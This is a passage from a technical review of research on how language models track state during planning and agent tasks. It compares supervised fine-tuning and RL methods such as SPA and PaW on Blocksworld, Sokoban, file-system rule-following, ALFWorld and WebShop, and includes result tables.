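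Newer and larger models can handle longer inputs, but they still have a limit. The team tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, all released in 2026. All four did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Compounding errors alone could cause this drop, because a model that is 99.9% accurate per step gets only 37% of 1,000-step sequences entirely right. Most plans in the fine-tuning experiments have fewer than 50 actions, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

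*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* provides only indirect evidence about RL because it does not compare models before and after RL. Neither SFT nor RL changes the number of layers in a network, so if the limit on state tracking comes from the architecture, teaching the model to write the state down is the more promising use of either method.

### Valid plans without a full model of the domain

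Fine-tuned planners can do very well on familiar problems without writing down any states. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) asked whether such planners also learn how the domain works in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They used SFT to train Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on a simplified package-delivery domain. On new problems of the same size, the models that wrote only actions produced valid plans that reached the goal 99% of the time on average.

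The researchers measured the models' knowledge in two ways. First, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict facts about the current state. The probes distinguished legal from illegal actions almost perfectly from the middle layers on. They could also detect whether the hand was empty, but they were poor at predicting which block was on which, the most important fact in Blocksworld. The network may still store that fact in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

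For the second measurement, they stopped at a random point in a plan and listed every possible next action, legal or not. They then checked whether the model gave every legal action a higher probability than any illegal one. The result depended strongly on the source of the training plans:

| Training plans | Valid plans, 3–5 blocks | Every legal action ranked above the illegal ones | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 8 blocks |
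|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks that never revisit a state | 99% | 36% | 53% | 6% |
| Solutions from a planning program | 100% | 9% | 59% | 14% |

The model trained on the planning program's solutions wrote perfect plans but passed the ranking test only 9% of the time. The SFT loss should produce this result, because it also lowers the probability of legal moves that are not in the example. A planner that never leaves a good path doesn't need to rank those moves, which matter only after a mistake.

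However, the model that ranked legal moves best reached no goals with more blocks (last two columns). Its training walks had at most five random steps and no goal, so it probably learned which moves are allowed but not how to reach a distant goal. Emami and colleagues used this experiment to test whether a better model of the domain goes with better generalisation, and in their results it does not. The figures for the planning program's solutions vary a lot between runs (59% plus or minus 27 points with six blocks), so their lead over the second row is uncertain.

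The study did not use RL. Its ranking test would suit RL-trained planners, since RL samples actions that are not in any example and penalises attempts that contain illegal actions.

### Writing the state down

Liang and colleagues measured what a model gains from writing out its steps. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with SFT on strings of six symbols and five operations, such as reversing a string or duplicating its symbols. Some models learned to write each intermediate result and others to give only the final answer. The table shows accuracy on chains of different lengths:

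| Training examples | Intermediate steps written? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| One step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Writing the steps greatly improved accuracy at every length, but errors still grew faster than they would have if accuracy per step had stayed constant. The first model solved 91.8% of three-step chains, so at the same accuracy per step it should have solved about 77% of nine-step chains, but it solved 22%. The model trained on three-step chains should have solved 98% but solved 79%. The first model had never seen a list of several pending operations, so a likely cause is that the longer prompts and notes were unfamiliar.

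The content of the notes also matters. In the full format, each step showed the current string and the operations still to come. Removing this information lowered accuracy on seven-step chains from 85.4% to 67.6%, but on three-step chains only from 96.9% to 95.6%. A model can evidently look back a few steps to reconstruct what a short note leaves out, but this becomes unreliable as the chain grows.

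Emami and colleagues also trained planners to write the entire state after every action, but this did not help. When the models trained on solutions from the planning program, the share of Blocksworld problems solved fell from 100% to 92%, although results varied between runs. In the delivery domain, models trained on random walks reached the goal only 5% of the time. With more training data, the models that write the state recovered to 97% on average. Writing every state makes each example much longer, so a model may need more examples to learn the format before it benefits.

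Written states can also become inaccurate. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, built an agent that keeps a structured record of its surroundings. One call to the language model chooses an action and a second updates the record. The agent worked in three simulated settings: moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a way through locked doors, and running a series of software tools that depend on each other's outputs. The simulator held the true state, so the researchers could check the record against it after every step.

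Success dropped sharply as the number of things to track increased. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, succeeded every time with five items and never with 20. Tests at more closely spaced item counts placed the drop at about 14 items for Haiku, 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. GPT-4o mini unexpectedly did better than the larger GPT-4o.

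In 71% to 78% of the runs that failed near the cliff, the agent's record of the state became mostly wrong before the agent attempted its first illegal action, typically two steps earlier. In the object-moving task, Haiku's record matched the true state 84% of the time three steps before the first illegal action, and 39% of the time when that action happened.

Small errors can compound into a sudden drop in success, so the drop isn't good evidence for the limit Song and Cai propose on how much state the agent can maintain. They argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a gradual decline, but over 40 steps, the longest run they allowed in their main experiment, 99.5% accuracy per step gives 82% success and 95% gives 13%. A somewhat larger state could produce the same sudden drop by making each update a few points less accurate. The order of failures is stronger evidence that tracking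 was the weak point. Song and Cai did not train any models, so their findings apply to RL only indirectly.

### Correct state, wrong action

A model can have the right state and still act badly. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) showed this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B as agents in a small file system. Each agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive and leave the locked ones alone. The first message listed which files were locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, the agent received a message that one file's lock had changed, without the new setting. A file that started locked was therefore unlocked after one message about it and locked again after a second.

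The researchers saved 400 moments from these runs for each model and varied what the agent had in front of it before choosing a command. The table counts attempts to move or delete a log file or the report file, and how many of them broke the rule:

| Before choosing a command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3-8B: rate | Qwen3.5-9B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 21 / 43 | 49% | 40% |
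| A row of dots as long as its usual reasoning | 27 / 58 | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different run | 23 / 28 | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every lock | 32 / 101 | 32% | 16% |
| Its own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 6% | 4% |

Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 49% to 6% with the model's own reasoning, but only to 32% with the accurate table. Even the drop to 32% overstates the table's benefit, because it came from Qwen3-8B attempting more than twice as many moves, while the number of violations rose from 21 to 32. Qwen3.5-9B made about as many violations with the table as without it.

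Poor tracking therefore only partly explains the agents' errors. In the full runs without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved files that the history listed as locked and that no later message had changed, so the model could have read their state directly from the history. Written reasoning apparently also helps by connecting the state to the rule before the model chooses a command.

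The content of the reasoning then largely determines what the agent does. Mouseli and Moayedi took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with the original reasoning, but moved it 43 times with the reasoning from the unlocked version.

Old notes don't adequately replace new reasoning. When an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked and a later message then locked it, Qwen3-8B without fresh reasoning moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 without the notes. Reasoning at the moment of the decision cut the 31 cases to 21, so it only partly corrected the outdated note. In longer runs of sixteen turns, however, keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered violations from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned afresh.

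Mouseli and Moayedi did not train the models, so their results are also indirect evidence about RL. But the results suggest a drawback to training that shortens or removes a model's reasoning, as both SFT on bare plans and RL on Sokoban did.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, also tried to separate tracking from planning, using the 8-puzzle. Eight numbered tiles slide around a 3×3 grid with one empty square until they are in order, which can take up to 31 moves. Four models attempted 50 puzzles without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a search method. It reached 68% with feedback, a hint about the length of the shortest solution, and up to three more attempts, taking an average of 24 minutes per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one of the 50 puzzles on the first attempt,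 and its most common mistake was an illegal move.

The researchers then tracked the board for the models. At each step, they showed the model the current board and a list of legal moves, asked for one move and carried it out. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every attempt, and GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it reached the 50-move limit.

This result doesn't prove that planning, rather than tracking, was the problem, because each request included only the previous move from the model's history. The model had no record of the positions it had already visited and no plan to continue from, so it had to work out a route again at every move, and returning to any earlier position ended the attempt. The same model had solved some whole puzzles when it could write out all the moves in one answer. The experiment shows that a correct board is not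 enough for choosing good moves one at a time, but tracking may still have mattered when the model had to do it.

The models in the study are also more than a year old. Newer ones plan considerably better. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' problems than the best classical planner. Companies use RL to train reasoning models such as GPT-5, but Schepanowski and Ling had no version from before that training, so we cannot tell from their results what RL contributed. The chess experiments give more direct evidence because they include RL-trained models. There, too, a reward for true statements about the board improved the statements but hardly changed the moves.

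### Teaching RL agents what their actions do

He and colleagues directly compared RL with supervised training on state tracking in their data-structure experiments, and RL held up better on longer sequences. Chen, Zhu and their co-authors instead examined whether RL works better when a model has first learned to follow the state.

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models with PPO on Sokoban, Frozen Lake and Sudoku. They suspected that the models could not make sense of the boards, and measurements of perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token, support this. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a perplexity of about 164 on a Sokoban grid, as if it were choosing among 164 equally likely symbols, though a square has only seven possible contents. Adding a sentence with the coordinates of the player, the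 box and the target reduced the perplexity to about 20.

Their method, called SPA, adds a supervised stage before RL:

1. The untrained model plays the game. On each turn it describes the current state, plans, predicts the next state and chooses its actions.
2. A program replaces the model's descriptions and predictions with the true states from the simulator. It keeps the model's plans and actions, good or bad.
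3. The model trains on the corrected text with the supervised loss.
4. PPO then trains the model to win, with the coordinates in the prompt.

The supervised stage needs no solver or expert. It mainly teaches the model what its actions do, and RL then teaches it which ones lead to a win. The table shows the success rate on a single attempt after 1,000 steps of RL. The methods in the last three columns include the coordinates, and "prediction reward" means an extra reward during RL for describing and predicting states correctly.

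| Game and model | Untrained | RL alone | RL with coordinates | RL with prediction reward | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3% | 25.6% | 52.7% | 44.5% | 59.8% |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5% | 31.4% | 26.2% | 31.9% | 49.7% |
| Sokoban, Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3% | 21.2% | 31.6% | 47.4% | 53.0% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.1% | 22.8% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 46.9% |
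| Frozen Lake, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.2% | 22.1% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9% | 7.6% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Frozen Lake, Llama-3.2-1B | 10.2% | 10.8% | 19.3% | 24.5% | 64.8% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 18.2% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.6% | 0% | 39.1% | 0% | 59.6% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 0% | 24.1% | 0% | 69.9% |
| Sudoku, Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.1% | 45.0% | 0.1% | 81.3% |

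SPA scored highest in every row, but the source of its gain differs by game. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, the coordinates account for 27 of the 34 points that SPA adds to plain RL. On Frozen Lake they account for 5.5 of 49, and the supervised stage accounts for the rest. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the pattern holds across four models.

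Chen and colleagues call the failure of plain RL "exploration collapse", in which success on a single attempt rises slightly while pass@8 falls. This happened to all four models on Frozen Lake. On Sokoban, it is clear only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose pass@8 fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. Pass@8 rose for the smallest Qwen model and for Llama. With SPA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a pass@8 of 69.5%.

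Further tests on Sokoban with this model show which parts of the supervised stage matter:

- **True states.** When the training text kept the model's own beliefs about the board, uncorrected, success after RL was 39.2%, below the 52.7% of RL with coordinates and no supervised stage.
- **Predictions.** In a version without coordinates, training on states and predictions raised success from 25.6% to 36.3%. Dropping the predicted next state but keeping the written plans wiped out the gain.
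- **Enough training.** One pass through the data gave 29.2% and five passes gave 59.8%.
- **The model's own play.** Replacing the model's actions with random ones gave 20.2%. The random version also used one fixed sentence as the reasoning on every turn, so the poor result may come from that as much as from the random moves.

The model predicted the next state correctly 31.9% of the time at the start of RL and 46.6% at the end, even though RL rewarded only success in the game. The trained model was still not an accurate simulator, since more than half of its predictions were wrong.

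The skills hardly transferred. A model trained on a 6×6 Sokoban grid with one box solved 0.9% of 10×10 puzzles with two boxes, and training on Sokoban did not improve results on Frozen Lake. Chen and colleagues also say that their small models beat OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model. On Sokoban, their 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on single attempts, scoring 59.8% against 45.8%. With eight attempts, the larger model led by 84.4% to 69.5%, even though it had not been trained on the game.

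SPA is evidence that supervised training and RL work well together, but it doesn't show that either is better, because its table has no row for a model that stopped after the supervised stage. The RAGEN study suggests that supervised training alone could compete with SPA. Its supervised model, also Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned from a solver's moves and solved 74.6% of its Sokoban puzzles, about twice the 36.7% that SPA reached with a model of that size. The test conditions may differ, and SPA doesn't need a solver, though it does need a simulator that reveals the true state.

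*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement and the separate stage. Every turn of an RL episode already ends with the environment's reply, which ordinary RL uses only as input for the next turn. The paper's method, PaW, also trains the model to predict that reply. The model can't see the reply when it chooses its action, and after training it plays exactly as before.

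The environment's replies contain many details that no model could predict, such as product codes in a simulated shop. The usual supervised loss has its largest gradients on those tokens. If the model gives the true token a probability $p$, the gradient on that token's score has size $1-p$, which is 0.99 when $p$ is 1%. PaW instead uses the loss $1-p$, whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 in the same case. It also skips tokens that the model already predicts confidently, trains only on replies to actions the model was unsure about, and reduces the weight of this loss term as the model starts to succeed.

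The tests used ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, and WebShop, which simulates online shopping. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that estimates the advantage of each action differently.

| Model and RL method | ALFWorld, RL alone | ALFWorld, with PaW | WebShop, RL alone | WebShop, with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 87.6% | 90.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
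| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

The gains are consistent but mostly smaller for the larger model, and the gain was only one point where plain RL already solved 90.8% of the chores. There was less to gain than in Sokoban because these environments describe their states in ordinary English, which is much easier for small models to read than a grid of symbols.

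The prediction reward did much worse in Chen and colleagues' comparison, and on Sudoku it left success near zero even where RL with coordinates had worked. They tentatively suggest that a second reward interferes with the first. The type of feedback may also matter, because a reward is a single number, even when given on every turn, and the model has to infer from it which part of its description was wrong, whereas a supervised loss on the true state or the actual reply gives a correction for every token. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of the reward method and say it may not show the method at its best.
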